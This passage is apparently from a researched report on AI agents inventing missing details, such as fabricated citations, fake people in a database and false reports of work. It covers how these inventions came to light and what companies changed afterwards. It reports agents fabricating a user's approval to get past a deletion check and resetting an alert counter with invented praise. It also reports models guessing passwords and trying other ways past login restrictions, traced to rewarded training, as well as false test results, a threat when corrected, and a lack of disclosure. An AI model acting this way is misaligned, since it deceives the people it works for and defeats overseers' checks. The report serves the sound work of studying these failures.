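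The article on Opus 4.7 correctly reports the model's scores of 89.5 and 91.8 per cent but misinterprets them. It concludes that leading companies record "input hallucination rates around 90 percent", when about 90 per cent of the answers were free of invention. It also calls the result similar to OpenAI's rates of 5.8 and 10.9 per cent, but those measure the share of answers that contain incorrect information, which is a different thing.

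Tests that provide no tool also leave out a situation that agents meet in practice, where the tool exists but returns nothing. By early June 2026, within a week of Opus 4.8's release, users of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code had filed bug reports about this. Claude Code can send several tool requests at once, and if one fails, it may cancel the others. According to the reports, the model then sometimes described results that no tool had produced. The reports give no rate, but they show that the problem persisted in the model with the best score on missing tools.

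### When the agent has to act

A model answering a single question can easily say that something is missing, but an agent halfway through a task has more reason to carry on. Anthropic reported in its February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that when the model had to forward an email that wasn't in the inbox, it sometimes wrote one itself and sent it.

Anthropic now tests for this behaviour by giving agents ordinary computer tasks whose intended solution is impossible. For example, it asks the agent to tag a GitHub issue (an entry in a project's list of bugs and requests) that doesn't exist. The agent should tell the user and wait, but one that fails the test might create the issue and tag it without saying so. The issue would then be real, so this isn't strictly an invented detail, but the user still wouldn't learn that the issue had been missing. The agent in the simulated software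 company did much the same when it changed another user's name to a colleague's.

Anthropic ran the test with several system prompts, some encouraging this kind of initiative and others discouraging it. Opus 4.8 did it less than every earlier Claude model with every prompt, and discouraging it lowered the rate further. This is consistent with the abstention tests in the previous section, where a clear instruction made a large difference.

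Another test had much worse results. In its September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with different safeguards, Anthropic describes tasks in which the agent started at a login screen without a username or password. Every Claude model then in service tried to guess them in 100 per cent of attempts. In about 20 per cent, Mythos 5.1 also tried more serious ways around the restriction.

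Anthropic traced the behaviour to training. A small share of the computer tasks used to train Mythos 5.1 had the same fault of requiring a login without supplying one. A model that guessed a common combination, such as "admin" and "admin123", could finish the task and earn the reward. Asking for the password would have earned nothing, since there was presumably nobody to ask. Anthropic then built the test from environments without this fault, and the model still guessed. Older models guess too, so they probably learned it in a similar way.

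This is the clearest example so far of training that rewarded filling a gap. It doesn't show that agents will invent payment accounts as readily, because a wrong password fails at once and the agent can try another, whereas a wrong account name looks fine to the agent until a customer complains. Guessing a login is also more serious than guessing an email address, since it is an attempt to get past a security measure.

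### What Anthropic sees in training and in its own offices

Anthropic's list of honesty tests for its later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, doesn't include the two sets of 500 prompts, so that series ends in May. The comparison for these models depends mainly on Anthropic's automated audit. One AI model plays the user and sets up a scenario for the model under test, and another scores the conversation on several dozen kinds of bad behaviour. One of these, "input hallucination", covers inventing or seriously misrepresenting files, tool results or earlier user messages.

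Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a slightly worse score for input hallucination than before, based on about 3,200 audit sessions, though the change was within the expected noise. In September, after about 4,100 sessions, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 hallucinated inputs "significantly less" than previous models. These scores are averages over thousands of sessions, many of which had nothing to do with missing inputs, so they don't measure how often a user should expect an invented file. Anthropic warns that they are useful mainly for comparing models.

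Anthropic also reviewed how Opus 5 behaved during the last phase of its training. Claude models read summaries of about 1.5 million attempts at tasks and about 400 full transcripts, and people checked the noteworthy claims. As with earlier models, Anthropic found some cases where Opus 5 fabricated program output, file contents or citations for work it had not done, and some where it made up missing inputs instead of saying they were missing. Anthropic gives no counts for either.

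It does give counts for agents' false reports about their own work, which Evan Ratliff complained about when his agents phoned him. A classifier flagged training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. On tasks common to all the compared models, it flagged 0.59 per cent of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.46 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. The rate was between 0.16 and 0.30 per cent for more recent models, and 0.18 per cent for Mythos 5.1.

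This is the best evidence that rates fell between model generations, because Anthropic used the same classifier and tasks throughout. The classifier flags only clear-cut cases, so the real rates are probably higher. Most of the improvement came soon after Opus 4.6, and Mythos 5.1 is no better than the best of the models in between. The tasks were training tasks, which may differ a good deal from the work customers give an agent.

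Anthropic still finds invented details when it monitors its own staff's use of Fable 5.1. In one case, a check required the user's explicit approval before the agent could delete something, and Fable 5.1 made up a quotation in which the user gave permission. In another, the agent had to count how many alerts in a row had gone without a human response. It claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had told it "well done Claude!", and reset the counter to zero. It also sometimes replaced an internal web address with a similar one that had the wrong ending.

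The invented approval belongs to a group of incidents that made up less than 0.01 per cent of the monitored completions (single responses by the model). The other two belong to a group that made up less than 0.001 per cent. These figures include only incidents the monitoring caught, and an automated monitor may fail to recognise a convincing invented quotation.

### Who has checked these results?

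Most of these figures come from a developer testing its own models, and in much of Anthropic's work the judge was also a Claude model. The audit of Mythos 5.1 was scored by its predecessor, Mythos 5, which also set up the scenarios with a variant of itself.

*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the system card is in places more reassuring than the evidence supports. One reason it gives is that the models acting as judges are so similar to the model they assess. It doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

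Anthropic has tested part of this objection. It had its models score transcripts of an agent at work, some containing bad behaviour, and told them that either Claude or another company's model had produced each one. Opus 4.8 gave about the same scores either way, while Opus 4.7 favoured Claude slightly, by up to 0.4 points on a ten-point scale. The experiment can't show whether a Claude judge overlooks the inventions that a Claude agent is likely to produce, because a judge with that weakness would overlook them under either name.

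Outside evidence is scarce, and it doesn't show steady progress. Andon Labs tests new Claude models in its simulated vending business. After Opus 4.7 behaved dishonestly there, Anthropic concluded that part of the model's training had contributed to this and removed that part for Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 didn't show the same behaviour, but it earned less because it fell for scams more easily and negotiated worse deals. Opus 5 then fabricated competitors' quotes in the same simulation, TechRepublic reported.

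OpenAI's newest model, Astra, is meant to fill in routine gaps in information from context and ask "when the answer could change the outcome", according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, it can ask a question and carry on with work that doesn't depend on the reply. If nobody replies, it makes sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits for a person on consequential decisions.

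This policy would have stopped the agent from inventing the payment account if the model had recognised the account as consequential, but a shop agent that treated the username as a routine detail would still fill it in. It also matters whether the agent tells the user what it assumed. The announcement is OpenAI's description of its own product, so it is weak evidence of how often Astra gets this right. On 9 September 2026, OpenAI added a caution to the alignment section of Astra's system card that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

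### Lower rates and more cases

Newer models probably invent less in some situations. The evidence of improvement is good for false reports of an agent's own work and fairly good for made-up tool results. Models made no measurable progress on missing attachments and conversations between April and May 2026, and every Claude model guessed when a login was missing. These results come mostly from one company, so we can conclude little from them about models from Google or the smaller models that companies run themselves, which did very badly in Hunter's test.

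The number of cases could rise even where the rates have fallen, if agents do more tasks. At Opus 4.6's rate of false reports, 100,000 tasks would produce about 590 false reports. At Mythos 5.1's rate, which is less than a third as high, 400,000 tasks would produce 720.

Longer tasks have a similar effect because they give an agent more chances to find something missing. The figures below are made up and are based on the assumption that each gap is independent of the others.

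| | Chance of inventing at each gap | Gaps in a task | Chance of at least one invention in the task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Older agent, short task | 10% | 10 | 1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65% |
| Newer agent, long task | 5% | 30 | 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79% |

The newer agent is twice as reliable at each gap in its information but is still more likely to invent something before it finishes the task. In practice the gaps aren't independent, since an agent that has made up a name will probably reuse it, and a good agent may ask about several gaps at once. Nobody has published how many gaps an agent typically meets in a task.

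Tests are least informative about these long tasks. Anthropic says its audit has blind spots, including very long sessions, several agents working together and tasks that can't be done as set. It adds that models may behave differently after the software shortens their history to fit the context window. Anthropic simulates this, but says its coverage of long sessions is limited. Kyle Law's memory document and the AI Village's notes built up over weeks or months, far longer than a test with a single prompt.

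## How did the inventions come to light?

Anthropic can count inventions in its tests because the testers deliberately remove an input and know what a truthful answer would be. In the reported cases, nobody had set up a test. The false details came to light because somebody happened to know they were false, somebody checked, or researchers later read the logs.

### People who already knew

The Andon Labs employee could tell Claudius that there was no Sarah without doing any research. The correction probably took only hours, since Anthropic says the quarrel that followed happened overnight. Claudius's story about phoning the lab's main office also failed because it reached someone who would know it was false, the co-founder Axel Backlund.

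Claudius had told both stories to the people they were about. The AI Village's agents, however, told other charities that Heifer had adopted their benefits tool. Heifer was the one organisation that could easily have denied this, but it apparently never saw the claim. GiveDirectly could have asked Heifer but didn't reply to the agents.

Christopher Rudge knew welfare law well enough to doubt that a book cited under Lisa Burton Crawford's name existed. Crawford works at the same university as Rudge, and the title seemed to him to lie outside her field. He told the Associated Press that it was either an AI hallucination or "the world's best kept secret". Crawford then confirmed to a journalist that she had written neither of the two books cited under her name.

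According to the journalist's enquiry, which the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations released, Crawford had also published blog posts with similar titles and a real book called *The Rule of Law and the Australian Constitution*. An official who searched online for one of the false titles would have found a real professor and several similar titles, and could easily have concluded that the footnote contained only a minor error.

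Rudge's expertise may also have influenced which errors came out first. The enquiry, dated 22 August 2025, lists legal works attributed to Crawford, Carolyn Adams and Terry Carney. It doesn't mention a nonexistent report that Deloitte's review cited twice and attributed to Björn Regnell, a professor at Lund University in Sweden. Tadros and Karp include that report among the references Deloitte later deleted. As a welfare lawyer, Rudge had no particular reason to know what Regnell had written about software.

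In Canada, The Independent contacted Martha MacLeod and Gail Tomblin Murphy, who could say at once that they had not done the studies the health plan credited to them. A real name helps a false reference pass at first, but it also lets a suspicious reader check with the person named.

Living people can also immediately recognise invented quotations attributed to them. Ars Technica's *Editor's Note* (2026) retracts an article containing quotations that an AI tool had generated and that the person named had never said. The technology news site had published the article on a Friday afternoon in February and retracted it within two days. Justice Jennifer Davies could have recognised the words attributed to her too, but a judge is unlikely to read a consultancy's report on welfare software.

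### People and agents who checked

Lemkin found the fictional people himself. According to Rebholz, he was spending about 80 per cent of his time clicking through the app to look for faults, and he had noticed the fake people by 13 July. No published account explains how he recognised them. He runs the community that the app was meant to serve, so he may have known many of the people who should have been there.

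Some of the agent's inventions were easier to detect than others. Lemkin saw on 18 July that the database was empty, and when he tried the rollback the next day, he found that the agent was wrong to say nobody could restore it. A false test result is harder to catch by looking at the screen, because a user who can't read code sees the same report whether or not the test ran. SaaStr now advises its readers not to believe an agent that says it has tested something.

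In the AI Village, Sonnet 3.7 exposed o3's made-up election result by opening the actual count, in which 9 of the 13 votes were against o3. Tekofsky writes that o3 had given up its position by then, although it went on claiming leading roles in later projects. The check worked because the other agents could read the votes. The claim that Heifer had validated the benefits tool was harder to check, because it was based on a reply to Sonnet 4.5, and most of the other agents seem to have had only Sonnet 4.5's summary. Opus 4.1 could have caught the error, because it had received a separate refusal from Heifer.

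Sonnet 3.7 was itself corrected by a fan, who emailed it about a promotion of its online store that had never happened. The fan wasn't a customer who had lost anything. The Village's work is open to the public, so any interested stranger could check whether an Instagram page existed. Tekofsky doesn't say how long the false report had stood.

Undelivered mail could have warned the agents without anyone's help. Sonnet 3.7 noticed the lack of replies, but silence is a poor clue because charities and journalists ignore plenty of unsolicited mail. Tekofsky traces the missing replies to made-up addresses but doesn't report that any agent worked out the cause.

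### Reading the logs afterwards

Most of what is known about the Village's inventions comes from people later reading the agents' emails, notes and reasoning. For example, only someone with access to Opus 4.1's notes could have seen that it had recorded Heifer's refusal alongside Heifer's supposed approval.

People reading the logs need some idea of where to look. Sonnet 3.7 had a reputation for honesty in the Village until Tekofsky read its outgoing mail. With o3, the project started from a guess that the agent forgets which of its details are placeholders, then compared o3 with the other models. While she was writing up the result, o3 did it again. Starting from a suspicion is a reasonable way to search a very large log, but it is better for confirming a suspected habit than for finding one nobody has thought of.

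Tekofsky also points out that falsehoods are relatively hard to catch and that GPT-5 had been in the Village for a much shorter time than the others. A newer model's clean record there may therefore mean only that people have had less of its work to read.

Anthropic uses an automated version of the same method to monitor its staff's use of Claude. The monitoring found that Fable 5.1 had invented an approval for a deletion, which the user might never have noticed.

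### Days and months

The sources give dates for only some of the discoveries.

| Invention | When it existed | When somebody noticed | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sarah at Andon Labs | 31 March 2025, afternoon | By that night | Hours |
| Ars Technica's quotations | Published on a Friday in February 2026 | By that Sunday | Two days at most |
| First fictional people in Lemkin's app | After work began on 10 July 2025 | 13 July | Three days at most |
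| References in Deloitte's Australian report | In the report by 4 July 2025 | By 22 August | Seven weeks |
| Studies in the Canadian health plan | Published in May 2025 | By 22 November | About six months |
| Claudius's payment account | Spring 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |
| The Village's claims about Heifer | Autumn 2025 | Unknown | Unknown |

These periods aren't strictly comparable. The period for Lemkin's app starts with the project, so the real interval may be much shorter. The periods for the two Deloitte reports start with the finished text, but the false references must have been in earlier drafts. The Canadian date is when The Independent published its findings, according to Paoli, so its journalists must have found the first false citation earlier.

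Even so, the choice of dates can't fully explain why the inventions came to light in days for Lemkin and weeks for Deloitte. Lemkin was using the agent's work as it appeared, for most of every day. Hardly anyone looks up a footnote, and a reader could follow the Australian report's argument without needing Crawford's book.

The department's secretary, Natalie James, gives 14 August as the publication date in a statement quoted by the news site Region (2025), although several press reports say July. Brookes's trade-press article *‘Failure on top of failure’* fits her date, because it says the review came out on a Thursday, as 14 August was. The false references had therefore been public for eight days when the journalist's enquiry arrived on 22 August. For about six weeks before publication, only the client and the consultants had the final text.

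Deloitte's staff had reviewed what the AI tools produced, after training that, according to Deloitte, covered the importance of checking all outputs against source materials. An official at the employment department had gone through the formatting. Neither caught the invention, which was found when someone who knew the literature read the report. Giving the same reviewers more time would probably not have helped much.

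After the first false reference was found, more errors came to light. The journalist's enquiry reached Deloitte early on a Friday afternoon, and the deputy secretary, Tania Rishniw, asked for an answer by the end of the day. On 27 August the journalist sent another enquiry, about court cases cited in the report. Deloitte then carried out a full review under its chief risk officer and found further errors. The corrected version still contained errors, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations replaced it in February 2026, seven months after Deloitte finished the original, without saying who had identified them.

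In the Replit case, too, Lemkin noticed the made-up data quickly, but the agent kept producing more of it for days after his first complaint.

The Canadian plan was public for about six months before anyone reported its false studies in November. Two months earlier, other reporters had exposed false sources in the province's education plan, and the Australian scandal had also broken since May. These discoveries probably led The Independent's reporters to check the plan, although they may have had other reasons.

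### Which inventions reveal themselves

How long an invention lasts also depends on what happens when somebody tries to use it.

| Invented value | What happens when somebody uses it | Who can notice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Email address | The recipient's mail server usually refuses the message | The agent, if it reads its inbox |
| Payment account | The payer can't find the name, or pays a stranger | The customer, or whoever compares orders with receipts |
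| Phone number | The call fails or a stranger answers | The caller and the stranger |
| Reference or court ruling | The reader can't find it | Anyone who looks it up |
| Person in a database | Nothing, until somebody tries to contact them | The user, or someone who knows who should be listed |
| Test result | Nothing, until somebody runs the test again | A person who can run it |
| Number of users | Nothing | Whoever has the service's records |
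| Testimonial from an unnamed teacher | Nothing | Nobody, without the agent's logs |

Anthropic doesn't report how anyone noticed Claudius's invented payment account, though it should have been one of the easier inventions to notice. If the username belonged to nobody, the error could have come out within minutes of the first attempt to pay. If it belonged to a stranger, the shop would have had to compare its orders with its receipts to find the error. Claudius did receive some payments through Venmo, and a few missing ones could have been hard to spot in a shop that was already losing money on metal cubes. It may also be that no customer or bookkeeper noticed, and that researchers found the messages when they read the Slack channel.

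Anthropic's phrase "for a time" fits all of these. But if customers could not find the account, several of them would probably have said so quickly, and the error would not have lasted long. The error is slightly more likely to have lasted if the account name existed or if customers rarely had to pay this way.

When Sonnet 3.7 gave journalists made-up player numbers for the puzzle game, they had no way to look up the true number. Only the people or agents running the game could know it, and the agents were making the claim. Ratliff caught his agent's 200 invented users because he owned the company. An investor who received the same figure by email would have had to trust it or ask for the records.

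Vague claims are even harder to expose. Heifer is a real charity, so anyone who doubted the agents' claim about it could have phoned to check. But Opus 4.1 did not name the "many teachers" it said had used the game in class, and Haiku 4.5 did not name the major healthcare organisations it mentioned in its emails. To disprove Opus 4.1's claim, an outsider would have to show that no teacher anywhere was using the game.

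Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) covers AI tools in general and says that users easily catch obvious inventions but miss plausible ones. It warns that people may stop checking if the tools become accurate often enough, though this is a worry and not a measured effect. Lemkin's valuation calculator gives it some support. The calculator's rounding error was a mistake rather than an invention, but it passed his basic tests because it appeared only when founders entered particular kinds of deal. It took three weeks to find, whereas he had spotted fictional people within three days.

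### Did any agent report its own invention?

In the documented cases, the agents rarely, if ever, disclosed their inventions unprompted. The Replit agent accepted responsibility for the empty database only "when pushed", according to Tom's Hardware. On 16 July it admitted to making up test results, but Lemkin had been accusing it of inventing data for three days, and the published accounts don't include what he had asked beforehand.

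Other agents did not admit their inventions even when someone pointed them out. Claudius responded with a threat when corrected about Sarah, and the GPT-5 agent at Andon Labs never admitted that its shopping-cart tool did not exist.

The closest thing to a voluntary disclosure is a note in o3's memory that described some data as "synthetic". The note was for its later self, and Tekofsky found it by reading the file. The label was accurate, so it could still have been useful to a user with access to the notes.

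As of October 2026, there appears to be no published case from this year in which an agent told its user, without being asked or accused, that it had invented a detail earlier in the task. There doesn't seem to be a test for this either. Anthropic's missing-tool and missing-attachment prompts measure whether a model admits to a gap before filling it. Anthropic's classifier for false final reports is closer to such a test, since it presumably wouldn't flag an agent that invented a result and then disclosed it, but the published rates don't separate these disclosures from tasks with nothing to disclose. A direct test would check whether an agent that made something up during a long task says so in its ordinary final summary.

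The lack of reported cases in which an agent promptly corrected itself is only limited evidence that such corrections are rare, because they don't generate incidents. If an agent had told a customer, five minutes after giving out a username, that it had guessed the name and would check, the customer would have waited for the right one and nobody would have written about it.

### What the known cases have in common

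For nearly every invention described so far, somebody other than the agent's user could check the claim or read the logs. The invented references appeared in public reports. Lemkin posted screenshots of his sessions every few hours. Sage lets people watch its agents, and Anthropic published an account of its own shop. This outside access affects which kinds of invention reach any source, including sources other than the incident registers.

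Known cases can't show which inventions are most common, because they overrepresent the ones that are easiest to notice. If agents made up 100 email addresses and 100 usage figures, and people noticed 80 of the addresses but only 2 of the figures, invented addresses would look 40 times as common. Invented figures and testimonials are probably much more common than the few examples from the AI Village and Ratliff's company suggest.

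Inventions are also more likely to come to light when a document contains many of them. Suppose each false reference has a 2 per cent chance of being looked up and reported by a reader. In the Final Report that Deloitte delivered, department staff marked 23 footnotes and reference entries as missing or nonexistent, so the chance of at least one being reported would be 1 − 0.98²³, or about 37 per cent. (This treats the 23 as independent, although six of them concern the same book.) After the first discovery, people examine the rest of the document. So the reports that become scandals are those with many false references, and a report with only one will usually go unnoticed.

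### Checking references by the thousand

An audit that checks every reference in a large set of documents avoids much of this bias, because it doesn't depend on a reader becoming suspicious.

The largest one here covered 2.5 million papers in a PubMed Central database of biomedical research. Topaz and colleagues, writing in The Lancet, found that nearly 3,000 of them, or about one in 830, cited papers that don't exist, and that the problem was growing rapidly. Jones (2026) reports this result in *my bot pen pal*, a blog post that reproduces an issue of the journal Nature's newsletter.

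Because the rate is so low, even a small error rate in the checking method could account for most of the 3,000. A method that wrongly flagged one honest paper in every 1,000 would produce about 2,500 false alarms in a set this size. A real reference can look nonexistent if its title contains a typing error or if it is a book chapter that the databases don't list. Topaz and colleagues may well have excluded such cases by hand, but the newsletter's summary doesn't give an error rate. A fake citation also doesn't prove that somebody used AI, since people have made up references without it, although the rapid growth makes AI a plausible cause.

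Companies that sell detection software have also started to audit consultancy reports. AI News' *Open-source protest hits AI agents & Prompt injection and supply-chain brittleness* (2026) reports that one of them, GPTZero, examined a KPMG report about AI agents. According to GPTZero, most of the references were fabricated, corrupted or pointed to the wrong sources, and only a small fraction cleanly matched a real source. News outlets had already been repeating the report.

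Only the fabricated references would count as invented details, and AI News doesn't report how many of the total were fabricated. A corrupted reference may be a real article with a wrong year, and a reference to the wrong source may be a human copying error. GPTZero also profits when people think such errors are widespread. Anyone with the KPMG report can easily test the claim by looking up the references, but AI News gives no error rate for GPTZero's method.

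Published details of some checks show that the checks themselves can contain substantial errors. Correcting a fault in Naboulsi's automated citation checker more than doubled the estimated effect of asking a model for citations. The department's staff flagged the wrong number for an Ombudsman's report in some of Deloitte's footnotes but accepted it in others.

All of these audits check references against a list of real publications. Hunter's email test could similarly check addresses against the companies' mail servers, although about a tenth of the addresses were at domains that accept mail sent to any address. No comparable list exists of a puzzle game's players or of the teachers who recommend it. To find invented claims about them, someone has to obtain the game's own records or read what the agent wrote while it was composing the email.

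## What was changed afterwards, who paid, and did it help?

After these cases, Anthropic, Replit and the organisers of the AI Village changed how their agents worked, and the Australian department that had hired Deloitte asked for money back. Few of the changes were aimed at invented details. Anthropic wanted its shop to stop losing money, Replit wanted to stop its agent from deleting live data, and the Village's organisers wanted their agents to stop bothering strangers. Some changes may have reduced inventions anyway, while others only limit the harm an invention can do.

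### Supplying what the shop agent lacked

In December 2025 Anthropic described a second phase of its office shop, in which Claudius had a tool for creating payment links. With this tool, an agent can send a customer a payment link without knowing the shop's account. If Claudius invented the Venmo username because nobody had given it the real one, the tool gives it a working way to take payment without that information.

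Anthropic's stated reason for the payment links is that they let Claudius collect the money before it orders the goods, so a dishonest customer can't leave the shop to pay for them. Anthropic's description of the second phase doesn't mention the invented account, so if the links prevented another one, this was probably a side effect.

Even with the tool, Claudius could still type a made-up username into Slack if the tool failed or a customer asked for another way to pay. It could also miscopy a link, as Claude Fable 5.1 sometimes did with internal web addresses. But a miscopied link would probably lead to an error page, whereas a made-up username can belong to a stranger who keeps the money.

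Anthropic also gave Claudius customer-management software to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. This should help when facts drop out of the context window, but only if the agent looks them up. Luna, the agent that ran Andon Labs' San Francisco store, had its attendance policy on file but didn't check it.

Anthropic changed the inventory system so that Claudius can always see what it paid for each item without having to look it up. This was meant to stop it from selling at a loss. Anthropic could have handled the payment account the same way, by adding a line to the system prompt with the username so that the agent would see it at every step. Anthropic doesn't say whether it did.

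### Making the agent check first

In the first phase, Claudius often quoted a low price and an over-optimistic delivery time when asked for a new product. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools before replying. Prices went up and waits got longer, but both became more realistic. Anthropic counts this among its most effective changes.

This change tells the agent to find a source before it states a delivery time, so it deals with invention more directly than the payment links do. Anthropic publishes no count of wrong quotes before and after the change. It describes the change as "forcing" Claudius to follow procedures, but it used a prompt, which a model can ignore. Anthropic did enforce a check on purchases, which still had to go through a human.

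The research step also covers only prices and delivery times. When Anthropic added a second agent as the shop's chief executive, staff voted on its name. One employee claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius accepted this without evidence. It eventually announced that a human employee called Mihir was the new chief executive. The claim about the votes came from the employee, not Claudius, but no procedure required Claudius to count them.

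The chief executive agent, Seymour Cash, once handled a missing number well. An employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour had found wholesale prices of $0.50 to $0.80 a pound, so it proposed $0.65, labelled this a "middle estimate" and listed getting exact quotes from suppliers as the next step. The contract was illegal because a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures, which the agents learned from another employee.

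### Why the shop's profits are weak evidence

The shop did much better in the second phase. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, and Anthropic opened more shops in New York and London.

It is hard to tell which change caused the improvement. Claudius moved from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5 while also getting new tools, new instructions and new colleagues. Anthropic kept adjusting the setup throughout and says there was no clean break between the phases. The customers' behaviour changed too, as employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for discounts.

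Comparing the shop before and after Seymour Cash became its chief executive can give a misleadingly good impression of Seymour's management. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and the number of free items halved, but Seymour also tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic concludes that the shop may have started to make money in spite of Seymour.

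Profit is also a poor measure of invention. The false Venmo account may have cost the shop very little, so the shop could have become profitable without inventing any less. One late-night exchange between the two agents suggests that unsupported figures persisted. Seymour celebrated an "infinite pipeline across 4 continents", although Anthropic's shops were in three cities on two continents. (Anthropic presents the exchange as spiritual rambling and doesn't say whether its numbers had any basis. More aggressive prompting later stopped the all-night conversations.)

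A better test would keep the model the same and change only one input at a time. Testers could ask the same agent several hundred times where to send a payment, with and without the account in its prompt, and with and without the payment tool.

### Replit's repairs

On 20 July 2025, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded to Lemkin's posts. Fortune reported that he promised to separate development and live databases automatically, improve rollbacks and build a mode for planning without touching the code. According to TechTarget, he also said a fix was coming for the agent's lack of internal documents.

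Replit first gave the agent access to all of the company's public documentation, according to *August 1, 2025* (2025), its list of that week's changes. In the same update, it redesigned the database screen to make it easier to tell the development database from the live one. The planning mode followed less than seven weeks after Masad's promise, according to Replit's *September 5, 2025* (2025). In this mode, the user and the agent discuss the work and draw up a to-do list, which the agent later carries out in a separate build mode.

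| Change | Effect on the deletion of live data | Effect on invented people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate databases | The agent can't change live data directly | Keeps them out of the live database, unless someone copies them in |
| Access to documentation | Doesn't prevent it, but the agent can find out how to recover | None |
| Planning mode | Nothing happens to the data while the user is planning | May reveal that the app has no source of real contacts |

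Of the changes, only the documentation gives the agent information it lacked. It should prevent inventions like the agent's claim that nobody could restore the database, provided the agent reads the relevant page. The planning mode gives the user a chance to find out what information is missing before the agent invents it, though the agent might not mention that anything is missing.

Separating the databases does the most to limit damage. Replit's current instructions, *Development and production*, explain that the agent can edit the development database but can only read a copy of the live one. Publishing a new version of an app also applies structural changes from the development database, such as a deleted column, to the live one, but Replit flags any that could remove data and waits for the user's approval. The command that emptied Lemkin's database could therefore no longer empty it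 without his consent.

Records of fake people can still end up in a live app, because users publishing an app for the first time may be able to copy its development data into the new live database. Replit warns that this data can include "test accounts, sample records, or incomplete content", but leaves users to notice them. An illustration in the instructions shows the copying option already ticked, although Replit doesn't say whether that is the default.

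The agent still writes the app's code. If that code adds sample people whenever the app starts, the published app will itself put them into the live database. If the code contains a built-in list of names, the fake people will appear on the screen without being in any database. The fake matching algorithm that Lemkin complained about was also code, so separate databases would not have stopped it.

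Some apps remained exposed much longer. Under Replit's older system, an app copied from another shared a database with the original and with the published versions of both. Replit shut down these shared databases on 8 June 2026, more than ten months after Masad's promise.

Anyone with a Replit account can check whether the block on live data works. The other fixes are harder to assess because Replit's announcements don't include figures on how often the agent made up data before or after the changes. Lemkin called the fixes "good, important steps on a journey" in his interview with Fortune, but said such tools weren't yet ready for many commercial uses.

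### The AI Village's ban

In an update to her account of the 300 emails, Tekofsky writes that the AI Village's organisers have told the agents not to send unsolicited email. The ban covers made-up addresses as well as real ones like Rob Pike's.

If the agents obey the ban, charities and journalists no longer receive false claims from them. But the ban doesn't make the agents less prone to such claims, and they can still put Heifer's supposed endorsement on a website or repeat it to each other. The ban also blocks honest emails to addresses that an agent has looked up properly. A person reviewing each message before it went out, as Willison suggested, could have let those through.

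The ban is an instruction, and nothing in Tekofsky's update suggests that the organisers also limited the email accounts. Such instructions have a mixed record. They helped in Anthropic's tests with impossible tasks, but Lemkin's eleven warnings did not stop the Replit agent. Tekofsky doesn't report how well the Village's agents have followed the new rule.

### Who got money back

On 8 September 2025 Tania Rishniw, the deputy secretary of Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, demanded that Deloitte repay its last instalment of A$97,587.11. She explained in a letter, which the department later released, that the payment depended on a final report that met professional quality standards, and that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about its use of AI.

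Deloitte refunded about 22 per cent of its A$440,000 fee, so the government still spent roughly A$342,000 on the review. A spokesperson for the department confirmed the refund to CFO Dive, an American news site for finance managers. *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report* (Paoli, 2025), whose headline gives the fee in US dollars, quotes Senator Barbara Pocock of the Australian Greens calling for Deloitte to return the whole sum. Her party's press release, *Greens slam Deloitte’s unethical behaviour and measly refund over AI report bungle* (Australian Greens, 2025), adds that the Department of Finance told senators it had learned of the errors from the media.

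Whether the 22 per cent refund was fair depends on how much the errors reduced the value of the work. The department accepts the review's findings, and most of the work concerned its own software, which is an argument for a partial refund. But officials spent time checking footnotes that the department had paid Deloitte to get right, and the refund equalled the last instalment, regardless of how many references were false.

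The department had also asked for a statement on how Deloitte verified the citations. Deloitte replied by letter on 26 September, calling the chief risk officer's review "independent" but not explaining how anyone checked the references. Its chief executive apologised on 14 October, five days after a minister agreed that the firm should. In that letter, Deloitte promised unspecified "appropriate actions" under its internal policies.

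The Indian broadcaster NDTV reported that Masad offered Lemkin a refund "for the trouble" and promised a postmortem of what had happened. NDTV didn't give an amount or confirm that Replit paid. A refund of Replit's charges would have been small compared with the 100 hours Lemkin thought he had lost. A published postmortem might have shown when the agent created the 4,000 fictional people, but Masad didn't promise to publish it.

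These refunds went to people who had bought something. People who had no contract apparently got nothing, although some of them spent time dealing with the consequences. Two representatives of Heifer wrote polite refusals to AI agents, and café staff in Timaru answered up to 20 calls a day meant for a hospital. Lisa Burton Crawford had to tell a journalist that she hadn't written two books attributed to her.

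### What governments ask of contractors

Australia's government has since tightened its rules for consultants. The Australian Department of Finance's *APS AI Plan* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary hearing in May, reports that firms on two lists of approved suppliers, one for management advice and one for staffing, must declare any planned use of AI. The department was also still updating the standard clauses in government contracts, which were due in early 2026 according to the timetable in the Digital Transformation Agency's *Appendix A*. Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors* quotes the plan, under which contractors remain fully responsible "regardless of whether generative AI is used".

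Other governments have similar rules, some older than the Deloitte case. The UK government's procurement notice *PPN 017* suggests that buyers may wish to make suppliers declare AI they are likely to use in delivering a service. The California Department of General Services' *Evaluation of Bids/Offers, Contract Award, and GenAI Disclosure* (2025) requires disclosure if generative AI produces any part of the work and materially affects the system, the risk to the state or the performance of the contract.

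The US General Services Administration, which buys for other federal agencies, has drafted a broader clause. Contractors would have 30 days after winning a contract to disclose every AI system they use for it, according to *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, a summary by the law firm Burr & Forman. In August 2026 suppliers were still objecting to a revised version. The Coalition for Government Procurement's *GSA AI Terms and Conditions Comments* (2026) argues that it departs from normal commercial practice.

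| Government | What suppliers must do | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Australia, two supplier lists | Declare planned use of AI | In force by May 2026 |
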